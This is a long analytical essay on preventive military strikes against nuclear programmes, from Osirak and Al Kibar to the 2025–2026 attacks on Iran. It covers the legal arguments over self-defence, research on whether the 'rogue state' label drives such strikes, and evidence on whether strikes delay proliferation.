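On 11 March 2026 the Security Council voted on two drafts, according to Security Council Report. Bahrain's text condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbours and its threats to shipping, and did not mention the attack that had started the war. It passed as Resolution 2817 with 136 co-sponsors, while Russia and China abstained. Russia's text named no country and called on everyone to stop fighting. Only four members voted for it, two against, and nine abstained. On 7 April Russia and China vetoed a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had eleven votes in favour, according to PBS NewsHour's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026).

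The Council condemned Israel in 1981 for attacking the Osirak reactor, but in 2026 it condemned Iran for how it retaliated when attacked. The two votes alone are not a fair measure of changed opinion, because Iraq never retaliated for Osirak, and Iran's attacks on countries that had not joined the war were a serious offence in their own right. Neither draft of March 2026 criticised the original attack, even though one came from Russia, and this is more revealing than the difference between the votes.

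The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reported that Iran's complaint cited Resolution 487, which condemned Israel's attack on Iraq in 1981. Iran had two disadvantages in relying on this precedent. The IAEA had vouched for Iraq's record under safeguards, whereas its Board had just found Iran in breach. And the United States, which had voted for Resolution 487, was now one of the attackers and could veto any condemnation. In 1981 the United States held that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" did not justify force against it. Just Security notes that the United States had never adopted preventive self-defence as a legal doctrine.

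### The last window of opportunity

Israel's claim of imminence relies on the middle reading of Article 51, under which a state may act before an attack begins. Middle East Eye reports that Marko Milanovic, a law professor at the University of Reading, distinguishes two versions of this reading. In the strict version, an attack is imminent only when it is about to happen. In the looser one, it is imminent if the enemy has the intent and the capability to attack and the defender has its last chance to prevent it.

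Even the looser version requires a real intention to attack, not just a weapon that might one day be used. Milanovic found that the strikes failed this test too, because nobody had demonstrated such an intention. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) quotes another specialist, Adil Haque, who saw no Iranian attack on Israel on 12 June 2025 that was either "occurring" or "about to occur".

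A few lawyers were more sympathetic to the first attack than to the second. Michael Schmitt, an American authority on the law of war, was open to the idea that Israel had acted in lawful anticipatory self-defence in June 2025. He and two colleagues saw no similar justification in 2026. The distinction is sensible because the first attack had delayed any Iranian bomb.

Israel nevertheless claimed twice in less than nine months that its window to act was closing. If a country rebuilds its factories, there could in principle be a second last chance to bomb them. But if every repaired centrifuge hall counts as a new last chance, a state determined to keep its neighbour disarmed can strike whenever its aircraft are ready. The only remaining limit would be the requirement to show hostile intention, and the two letters' evidence of that was mainly slogans, past crimes and the character of the regime.

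### An armed conflict said to be under way

The other argument does not depend on imminence. A state already fighting a lawful war of self-defence does not have to prove that an enemy attack is imminent before each battle. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar, wrote that such a state could fight on until the enemy was "utterly crushed". If the United States and Israel were already fighting such a war against Iran, the attack of February 2026 was part of it and needed no separate proof of imminence.

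Just Security objects that this confuses the law on how states may fight once a conflict exists with the law on whether they may resort to force at all. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 legal. Washington's argument also fit poorly with the facts. Its defence secretary had announced in June 2025 that the war was over, and in 2026 the administration sent new notifications to both Congress and the Council.

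Shany and Cohen offer a better version of the argument for Israel. They accepted the June 2025 operation as part of Israel's defence against an attack that began on 7 October 2023, because Iran was heavily involved in its allied groups' actions. By February 2026, Israel had agreed to ceasefires with Iran, Hamas and Lebanon, and Shany and Cohen found the argument much harder to sustain. Other lawyers applied a stricter test from the start. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that arming and supplying a rebel group is not itself an armed attack.

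The critics may have been too sure of the facts. Another Just Security article argued that their certainty did not match the complexity of the case, and that the hostilities with Iran were fundamentally different from, for example, the American raid on Venezuela in January 2026. Iran and Israel had exchanged missile fire in 2024, so their conflict was real. But if a war had been going on since 1979, Iran could also have lawfully bombed American bases on 27 February 2026 without showing that an attack was coming, and neither Washington nor Israel would accept that. Lewis and Zengerle quote Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, who called Rubinstein's theory "defective and overly permissive".

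Most lawyers in the debate thought that both arguments removed the limit on preventive force. The first lets the attacker decide when its last chance has come, and the second lets it attack at any time if the two states have a long enough record of hostility. AALEP's *Letter of Over 100 International Law Experts on Iran War* reproduces a protest by lawyers in the United States, who found "no evidence" of an imminent Iranian threat.

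### The rules on attacking nuclear sites

A state that may lawfully use force must still obey the rules on targets. The most specific is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A generating station loses this protection only if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support.

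This rule would protect the working power reactor at Bushehr in most circumstances. It does not cover enrichment plants such as Natanz and Fordow, or a research reactor such as Osirak. Israel, the United States and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but they are still bound by the general customary rules, which allow attacks only on military objectives, forbid attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and require precautions.

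Whether an enrichment plant is a military objective depends on what it contributes to the enemy's military action. A plant that makes fuel for a power station contributes nothing, but a plant that makes bomb material for a weapon still being designed is a difficult case. The danger to civilians was smaller than many people feared, because enrichment plants hold uranium gas, which is mainly a chemical hazard near the site, whereas a running reactor contains intensely radioactive waste. Grossi told the Council in June 2025 that there was contamination inside the Natanz site but that radiation outside was normal. He warned that a direct hit on the reactor at Bushehr would be far worse. Israel also bombed a heavy-water reactor at Arak, but it was unfinished and had no fuel in it.

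On the first day of the 2025 war, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi recalled resolutions in which the agency's members had declared that any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter and international law. The resolutions are not binding, and the attackers deny that Iran's plants were peaceful. In a letter to the Security Council, which the United Nations (2025) circulated, Iran stressed instead that Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan were under safeguards. Inspectors' access to a plant makes it harder to divert uranium there unnoticed, but it does not prove what the owner intends. In September 2025 Iran proposed a new IAEA resolution against such attacks but withdrew it before a vote, amid reports of American pressure.

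India and Pakistan have a clearer rule. An agreement they signed in 1988 bars each from attacking the other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites each January. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, whether or not their purpose is peaceful.

### A changed rule or a broken one?

Shany and Cohen see two ideas behind the mild Western reactions. One is that an attack can be illegal but legitimate, as many people said of NATO's war over Kosovo. The other is an old right of self-preservation, under which no law can require a state to wait for its own destruction. They consider both ideas dangerous but expect governments to keep relying on them while the Security Council fails to deal with threats like Iran.

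Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* replies that a new rule would have to apply to every state, and that neither attacker proposed one. Neither asked the Security Council or the General Assembly for approval. If a government may attack a regime that kills its own people or threatens its neighbours, other states could use the same test against Israel or the United States. The article also objects that no UN body had placed Iran outside the law's protection, and that the attackers could not do so by themselves. Some of their supporters disagreed. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The February 28 Joint Kinetic Operation and the Exercise of Preemptive Self-Defense* (2026) defended the strikes as a "necessary enforcement" of Articles 2 and 4 of the Charter. Article 4 covers the admission of "peace-loving" states to the UN and does not authorize force against other states.

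The reply is more convincing. Even friendly governments mostly praised the goal while avoiding or conceding the legal point, which falls short of accepting a new practice as law. The United States and Israel claimed to be using the existing right of self-defence. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. By that standard, their attacks in 2025 and 2026 broke the ban on preventive force but did not change it.

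The ban is nevertheless weaker than it was after Al Kibar. Unlike in 2007, the attackers made legal claims in letters to the Security Council, and if a government repeatedly declines to answer them, lawyers can later argue more strongly that it agreed. So far Russia, China, Spain, Pakistan and others have objected openly enough that it is hard to claim states generally accept the attacks as legal. Their objections did not stop the second attack, and by the end of 2026 the United States was threatening a third.

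## Does the outlaw label cause strikes or only excuse them?

When the United States defended its bombing of Iran in 2025, it called Iran a "rogue regime" and cited four decades of misconduct. Such language could be connected to an attack in three ways.

Calling a state an outlaw may help cause strikes by leading officials to see its nuclear programme as a threat when they would otherwise have tolerated it. If so, we would expect officials to be more alarmed, even in private, by a labelled state than by an unlabelled one with similar equipment, and to become more willing to attack once the label is established.

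The label may instead excuse strikes that leaders want for other reasons, such as an old rivalry, because attacking a state with a bad reputation brings less political backlash. If so, governments will consider bombing respectable states as well as outlaws, but they will go through with it more often against outlaws, and they will worry about condemnation in their private discussions.

The label may instead be only an excuse that a government adds after deciding to strike. If so, a good reputation would not protect a target, and accusations about its character would come late.

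Strikes that governments planned and then dropped are more useful than those they carried out for judging whether the outlaw label causes strikes or only excuses them. When a strike goes ahead, the fear, the label and the excuse usually appear together, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### Plans that governments dropped

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, lists several such plans that were dropped, including Egyptian plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, a Soviet request in the 1970s for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant, and Pakistani discussion of raids on India in 1984. The United States never put Israel, South Africa or India on its list of rogues, so governments have evidently considered bombing the nuclear programmes of states that did not carry that label.

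China in 1963 was as much an outlaw, in American eyes, as Iraq or Iran became later. The United States had fought it in Korea, did not recognise its government and worked to keep it out of the UN, whose General Assembly had condemned it for aggression in 1951. President Kennedy's officials examined ways to stop China from getting a bomb, and Fuhrmann reports that these included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about helping, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, after Kennedy's death, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack, but agreed to reconsider if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb the next month.

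Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta is the reverse case, because Pakistan had powerful friends and was not labeled an outlaw. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, considered attacking the plant in 1982 and 1984, and her son Rajiv did so in 1986–87, each time as a joint operation with Israel. According to one account that Fuhrmann cites, she had approved a raid before India called it off at the last minute. The evidence comes mainly from later books, so the details are uncertain. Pakistan could have bombed Indian nuclear sites in return, and Fuhrmann thinks war would probably have followed. Officials in New Delhi also feared that "the international community would condemn us". Pakistan was then the main route for American aid to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, so India had reason to expect trouble from Washington.

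In 1994 North Korea was labelled a rogue state and had an IAEA finding against it. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". South Korea had seriously considered raiding Yongbyon in 1991, but Kim Young-sam, its president in 1994, later said he had opposed an American strike. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June 1994, and that October North Korea agreed to freeze its programme in return for two light-water reactors.

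| Target | Standing at the time | Feared retaliation | Other governments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Unrecognised by Washington, condemned by the UN | A wider war in Asia | The Soviet Union would not help | Nuclear test in October 1964 |
| Kahuta, Pakistan, 1982–87 | No label, large American aid | Raids on Indian nuclear sites, probably war | Israel was a possible partner; the United States backed Pakistan | Pakistan got the bomb |
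| North Korea, 1994 | Rogue label and an IAEA finding | An attack on South Korea | South Korea's president opposed a strike | Agreement to freeze the programme |

Fear of retaliation explains this restraint better than the label does. The would-be attacker feared retaliation in all three cases, while the label was strong in two and missing in the third. Other governments also mattered, but not consistently, since India had a willing partner and still held back. North Korea is the hardest case for the idea that the label causes strikes. The Clinton administration already regarded the country as a rogue and planned an attack, but then chose a deal.

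Fear of retaliation does not always prevent a strike. Israel knew in 2025 that Iran would respond with missiles, but attacked anyway. These histories are also an incomplete record of what leaders thought. Officials like to remember their own caution, and they have more reason to write about wars they avoided than about plans they never took seriously.

Osirak poses a different problem for the label hypotheses. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, when hardly anyone in Washington spoke of rogue states. The United States had Iraq on its list of terrorism sponsors but removed it in February 1982, eight months after the raid, so Israel cannot have been following an American campaign to make Iraq an outlaw. Prime Minister Begin already saw Saddam Hussein as a man preparing another Holocaust. A state may therefore be an outlaw to its enemy long before anyone else considers it one. In such a case,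 the enemy's fear probably came from the wars the two had already fought rather than from a label.

### Who gets attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) ran the first statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. They collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons, and tested which features of the two states made an attack more likely.

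Three features stood out:

- The two states had fought each other before.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly authoritarian.
- The two states had divergent foreign policies, which political scientists usually measure by comparing alliances or votes at the UN.

Fuhrmann and Kreps interpreted all of these as sources of fear. A government worries most about an old enemy getting a bomb, especially one whose ruler answers to nobody. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was one of the last countries to consider normal relations with Israel. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that the two countries had never fought a major war.

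Of the study's results, outsiders have checked the one for past conflict. The journal version, published under the same title (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010), gives past conflict a coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 by rerunning the original code on the original data. An estimate nearly three times its standard error would seldom arise by chance if past conflict made no difference. But the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the study is much better evidence that past conflict matters than of how much it matters. The rerun confirmed the arithmetic but did not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps were right to count a particular plan as serious.

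Fuhrmann counts only a little more than a dozen attacks since 1941, and several were part of a series, such as the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's repeated bombing of Bushehr. None of the states attacked had a democratic government. Two of the plans that governments dropped were against democracies, Egypt's against Israel and Pakistan's against India. Democracy may protect a state when an attacker is deciding whether to go from planning to bombing, but with only two cases the pattern may be a coincidence, and Egypt and Pakistan were also both weaker than their targets.

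Most of the attacks, including Iran's raid on Osirak and the coalition's bombing of Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Johnson's advisers had kept open the option of attacking China's nuclear sites in the same circumstances. A government already at war has accepted most of the political consequences of using force, so it can add a reactor to its target list without having to defend a separate decision. This fits the permission hypothesis, although the war, rather than an outlaw label, made the attacks politically acceptable.

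The study does not measure the label, and adding it as a variable would be hard. The states Washington called rogues were authoritarian and had hostile foreign policies, and the United States had fought some of them, so they already had the features that predict an attack. With so few cases, a statistical test could not show whether the label made an attack any more likely. The data begin in 1941 and show that the pattern is much older than the word "rogue".

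The statistical evidence conflicts with the case histories on whether the likely consequences of a strike deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does so, and attackers seem willing to accept severe consequences when they feel threatened enough. Yet Fuhrmann writes that the United States decided against striking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that India feared condemnation if it struck Kahuta. He admits in a note that many of the factors he discusses relating to a strike's consequences and chances of success had no significant effect in the statistical analysis.

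The case histories and the statistics could both be right. A general measure of military strength would miss North Korea's ability to shell Seoul, which is what worried American commanders in 1994. Governments that expect ruinous retaliation may also never seriously plan an attack, so they would not appear in the data. So the case histories are probably better for explaining why a particular government held back, and the statistics for identifying which governments think about attacking.

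### What leaders believe

China's standing in Washington hardly changed between 1963 and 1964, but the president did. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark uses this to argue that the decisive factor is what a leader believes about nuclear weapons on taking office. *Article Review 91* (Volpe 2018), which reviews Whitlark's 2017 article, explains that she distinguishes considering force from using it. By her definition, leaders consider force when they assign officials to study the question and ask them whether an attack is feasible.

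Kennedy was a pessimist about proliferation. He had long worried that new arsenals would lead to accidents and that one country's bomb would prompt its neighbours to build their own, and he did not think deterrence would work on Mao Zedong. Whitlark calls Johnson a "weak optimist" who trusted deterrence more and saw less danger in a Chinese bomb. In her theory, leaders ignore the military option only if they believe both that the spread of nuclear weapons is not very dangerous in general and that the particular adversary can be deterred. Even an optimist will consider an attack if the adversary seems expansionist and hard to deter.

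The label could most plausibly cause a strike through the second belief. "Rogue state" suggests a government that ordinary threats will not restrain, as President George W. Bush argued before the invasion of Iraq. Accepting this description would give a leader an additional reason to attack.

Volpe finds several weaknesses in Whitlark's theory. Johnson ordered no studies of an attack on China, perhaps because he already had Kennedy's. After the Chinese test, he also set up the Gilpatric Committee, a group of outside advisers that did examine the use of force, though Whitlark does not count it because its members were not officials. Johnson later championed the NPT, which does not fit the theory's view of him as an optimist.

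A larger problem is that few American leaders seem to be real optimists, yet preventive strikes are rare. Something other than optimism must have held back President George H. W. Bush's administration, which included famous pessimists such as Dick Cheney. Its senior officials insisted on keeping force "off the table" over North Korea because they thought even discussing it might spoil their diplomacy.

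Whitlark later extended the argument to a book. According to Georgia Tech, it compares five presidents and several Israeli prime ministers and treats leaders' personal beliefs as the driving force behind counterproliferation policy. Kennedy and Johnson faced the same outlaw and reacted differently, which makes it hard to explain their reactions by the label alone. But the comparison cannot show where a leader's beliefs came from. Years of hearing a country described as lawless may shape a politician's views long before he takes office, and that influence would leave few traces in the archives.

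### What voters will support

Experiments can avoid part of this problem, since a researcher can change the description of a country and leave everything else the same. Tomz and Weeks (2013) did this in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* with nearly 1,300 American adults and about 760 British ones. Respondents read about an unnamed country close to building its first nuclear weapon, which was randomly described as either a democracy or not a democracy. They then said whether they would support a military strike on its nuclear sites.

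| Sample | Support for striking a non-democracy | Support for striking a democracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53% | 42% | 11 points |
| United Kingdom | 34% | 21% | 13 points |

Whether the target was described as a democracy or a dictatorship clearly affected support for a strike, enough in the American sample to turn a minority into a majority. Nationality mattered more, since Americans were more willing to bomb a democracy than the British were to bomb a dictatorship.

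Tomz and Weeks also asked why, and found that respondents considered the democracy less threatening and thought it less moral to attack, but expected a strike's costs and chances of success to be about the same. These two reasons correspond closely to the hypotheses that the label causes strikes by making people more afraid, or excuses them by making people feel better about an attack. The survey suggests that both happen. The evidence about reasons is weaker than the evidence about the gap, because the researchers could randomly assign the type of government but not people's fears or moral judgements.

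Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argued in *Separate but Unequal* that the gap arises because Americans picture a mostly white country when they read the word "democracy", and this makes them reluctant to attack it. If they were right, a list of outlaw regimes might owe much of its effect to racial prejudice.

In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed their critics' data and found little evidence that race explains the effect of democracy on support for war. Telling respondents the country's race barely changed the effect of democracy, which went from 0.31 to 0.25 points on the survey's scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents were also not significantly more willing to bomb a mostly non-white country than a mostly white one. In an earlier survey, only about 16 per cent had guessed that a democracy was probably majority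 white, compared with 6 per cent for a non-democracy. In the critics' larger second survey, describing the country as non-white appeared to shrink the effect of democracy, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The reply is convincing about these experiments, though respondents may hide their prejudice or be unaware of it.

The surveys have a more basic limit. They described the target as "not a democracy", which is much milder than "rogue state", a term that also implies terrorism and broken treaties. The stronger term might widen the gap, or it might add little for people who already expect the worst of dictators. Respondents also judged an imaginary country, without seeing pictures of casualties or hearing counterarguments from opposition politicians. And presidents can order an air strike without majority public support. In a similar experiment in Brazil and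 China, UN approval affected support for force more than the target's type of government did, which suggests that the legal case for a strike may matter more than the target's reputation.

### Permission, with conditions

Of the three hypotheses, permission fits the evidence best. Governments have considered bombing states in good standing, so the wish to strike does not depend on the label. But they worried about how a strike would look before they decided on it, which they would not have done if justifications were only added afterwards. India, for example, feared condemnation over Kahuta. George W. Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007 partly because he doubted the intelligence, but he also recalled in his memoir, in a passage that Fuhrmann quotes, that "bombing a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". He was confident that the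 air force could destroy the reactor, but he had no case he could make in public, and Syria's poor reputation was not enough to give him one.

The cover hypothesis explains some of what governments say after a strike, such as the American letter of June 2025. It does not explain why American officials called Iran a rogue state for decades before they had an attack to defend, or why Israel bombed Al Kibar and then said nothing about it for ten years.

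The case that the label causes strikes is weaker but has some support. Leaders seem to ask whether an adversary can be deterred, voters find dictatorships more threatening, and the argument for invading Iraq in 2003 relied heavily on the idea that rogues could not be deterred. We can't tell from speeches whether Bush and his advisers believed this argument or merely found it useful. Iraq had also been labelled a rogue for a decade by then, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 better explain why the invasion came when it did.

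The timing also makes it hard to argue that the label caused the strikes on Iran. An American congressman called Iran a rogue in 1987, but the United States did not bomb its nuclear plants until 2025. Seven presidents served in that time without attacking them, including Donald Trump in his first term. By 2025 Iran had far more enriched uranium than before, but it was also much easier to attack, because Israel had severely weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences the previous year.

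## Do strikes stop a state from getting the bomb?

A strike on a nuclear programme can succeed by destroying equipment, delaying the bomb, or making the government stop wanting one. Satellite photographs usually show within days whether a building is gone. The delay is harder to judge because nobody knows how fast the programme would have moved without the attack. The government's intentions are even harder to observe, but they matter most in the long run because a determined government can rebuild.

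An attack can therefore do all the damage its planners wanted and still bring the bomb closer. Suppose a programme is ten years from a weapon at its present pace, and a raid destroys three years' worth of work, leaving thirteen years to go. If the raid frightens the government into doubling the pace of work, it will finish in six and a half years, sooner than if nobody had attacked. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this kind of result the "preventive war paradox", and Osirak is one of his examples.

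### What Iraq did after Osirak

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid on Osirak had delayed Iraq by as many as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, disputed this in 2005. He collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made:

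| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Five kilograms of plutonium is enough only for a very sophisticated bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to build. The estimates also hold only if nobody noticed the diversion. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on the site. They would also have used up fuel faster than research required, and France could have refused to send more. Reiter concluded that the inspectors and the French would probably have stopped the diversion.

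The raid destroyed the reactor but also removed that obstacle. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in detention since 1979, and later put him in charge of the programme. By Jafar's account, Saddam asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons and Iraq could not, and ordered him to build one in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

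Those figures are uncertain. Modern War Institute describes only a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and the $10 billion looks like total spending up to 1991. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the decade, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. But the Iraq Survey Group also found that the loss of the reactor "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

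In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used newer Iraqi sources and went further than Reiter. She found that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. Reiter thought Iraq was already trying to build a bomb. Saddam had described the French purchase in 1975 as a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and he reportedly ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979. The story of that order comes from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel called a "professional liar", so it is uncertain how organised the effort was before the 1981 raid. Both scholars found that Saddam's commitment grew after it.

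Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 war exposed its programme. Jeremy Tamsett, whose article Reiter considered the best defence, argued that the loss of Osirak had pushed Iraq from plutonium into uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. Reiter answered that Iraq was making progress. In August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Litwak called Iraq's bomb design workable, but Reiter listed several unsolved problems that would have delayed a plutonium bomb as well, including the explosive lenses and a warhead small enough for a missile.

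The defenders are right that Iraq never got the bomb, but it was the war over Kuwait and the inspections after it that stopped Iraq. Israel could not have foreseen in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and lose. The critics are also guessing when they assume that France and the IAEA would have stayed alert for a decade, and Reiter conceded that an Iraq frustrated by inspectors might have pursued the bomb in secret anyway.

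### The record of other strikes

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined whether each of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused delay, but the effect was "rather modest". Wartime attacks achieved less, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

Fuhrmann's survey includes attacks that failed or only partly succeeded. British commandos failed to destroy the Norwegian heavy-water plant in 1942, and hundreds of bombs dropped on it in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. In 1991 American aircraft heavily damaged some Iraqi plants but did not attack others because the Americans did not know they existed. An enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah survived the war largely intact, so the US Navy had to attack it with cruise missiles in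 January 1993.

The good result for peacetime strikes depends on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two since 1941, Osirak and Al Kibar, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, a summary of their research. If Reiter is right about Osirak, that leaves one. Iraq and Syria were both vulnerable because each had put its main facilities in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. Fuhrmann and Kreps also thought that a strike can "stigmatize" a programme and frighten suppliers away, as when France declined to rebuild Osirak. Reiter accepted that the raid had put France off, but he thought this made little difference because inspectors would have kept Iraq from making plutonium at the reactor anyway.

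Kreps and Fuhrmann pointed out that the successful strikes came long before any threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. A government that waits until the danger is plain to everyone will have a better legal case, but will probably face too many targets for a strike to work.

Syria is the best example for supporters of strikes. Israel destroyed the Al Kibar reactor, and no one has shown that Syria started another. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), by a former Israeli intelligence analyst, counts the strike as the end of the programme.

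In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for International Security, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how far the programme has got. A state with one reactor may find it too expensive to start again, and may not find anyone willing to sell it another. A state close to making its own bomb material may give up or rebuild. A state that already makes the material can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists are too committed to stop. Syria was near the beginning, with no known reprocessing plant.

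Nobody knows whether President Assad still wanted a bomb after 2007. He had about three and a half years to start again before Syria's civil war began, and after that he had more urgent problems. Islamic State captured the area around Al Kibar in 2014, which Israeli officials later cited as another reason to welcome the raid. Having destroyed the reactor by then was a real benefit, though no one could have predicted it in 2007.

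### How much damage did the strikes do in Iran?

Iran was at the other end of Braut-Hegghammer's scale. She warned in 2011 that Iran could already make bomb material but that its leaders had apparently not agreed to build a weapon, and that an attack might persuade them to. Fuhrmann and Kreps were also sceptical of an attack, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, perhaps including some nobody had found, and had its own experts to repair the damage.

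Officials gave very different estimates after the strikes of June 2025.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Night of the American strikes | Enrichment sites "obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked first assessment | 24 June | Delay of a few months |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | 25 June | Several key plants destroyed; years to rebuild them |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Delay of many years |
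| Rafael Grossi, IAEA director general | Late June | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| Pentagon | 2 July | Delay of one to two years |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding whole plants, while Grossi meant a few groups of centrifuges. The leaked assessment was preliminary and made with low confidence. The American and Israeli leaders who had ordered the attacks had an obvious interest in a high figure. They also went to war again eight months later, which suggests that the first strikes had not removed the danger for many years, although by then they had other targets as well.

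The strikes destroyed a great deal of equipment. How much time they gained depends mostly on what happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched.

### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are the uranium-235 needed for a bomb. Enriching to 60 per cent removes about 988 of the others, and reaching bomb grade then requires removing only about four more. A small hidden plant could do this last step, so the loss of the large halls at Natanz and Fordow matters much less if the stockpile survived.

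No inspector has seen Iran's highly enriched uranium since the strikes. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current inventory. The strikes may have destroyed or buried some of the uranium, or Iran may have moved it. The whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unknown, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day.

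Inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites in stages, according to the Persian text of the IAEA's latest report, which Tabnak published. The agency stopped its checks when the bombing started and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors then returned to several undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran Research Reactor, Castanet reported in *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against the country. A year later, Bushehr was the only site inspectors could visit.

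In that latest report, dated 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. He was also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has ever entered. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due the next day, when Israel began bombing. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, cites a Reuters report that diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels under Isfahan, near where Iran stored its uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

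Five days after the report, Grossi told journalists that the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In June he had mentioned a "widespread impression" that the most enriched uranium was still near Isfahan. The United States does not seem sure either, since the State Department has offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work.

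Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that the agency's request to visit the bombed plants was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. The accusation is convenient for Iran, but a careful survey of the damage would also help an attacker choose what to hit next. A country that expects more bombing therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide, and other governments can't tell whether it is refusing for that reason or to hide something.

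Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute think tank, expected Iran to try to rebuild after a strike, perhaps in small plants in residential areas or, more likely, deep underground. He thought the attackers might need more strikes and sabotage for months or years. Braut-Hegghammer doubted that repeated strikes could be a lasting solution. The attackers would also need to know where to aim, and they had learned where the uranium was from inspections that the first strikes ended. Even the BESA Center, in a favourable account, rates the result in Iran as "mixed" and accepts that the attack may speed up secret work on a weapon.

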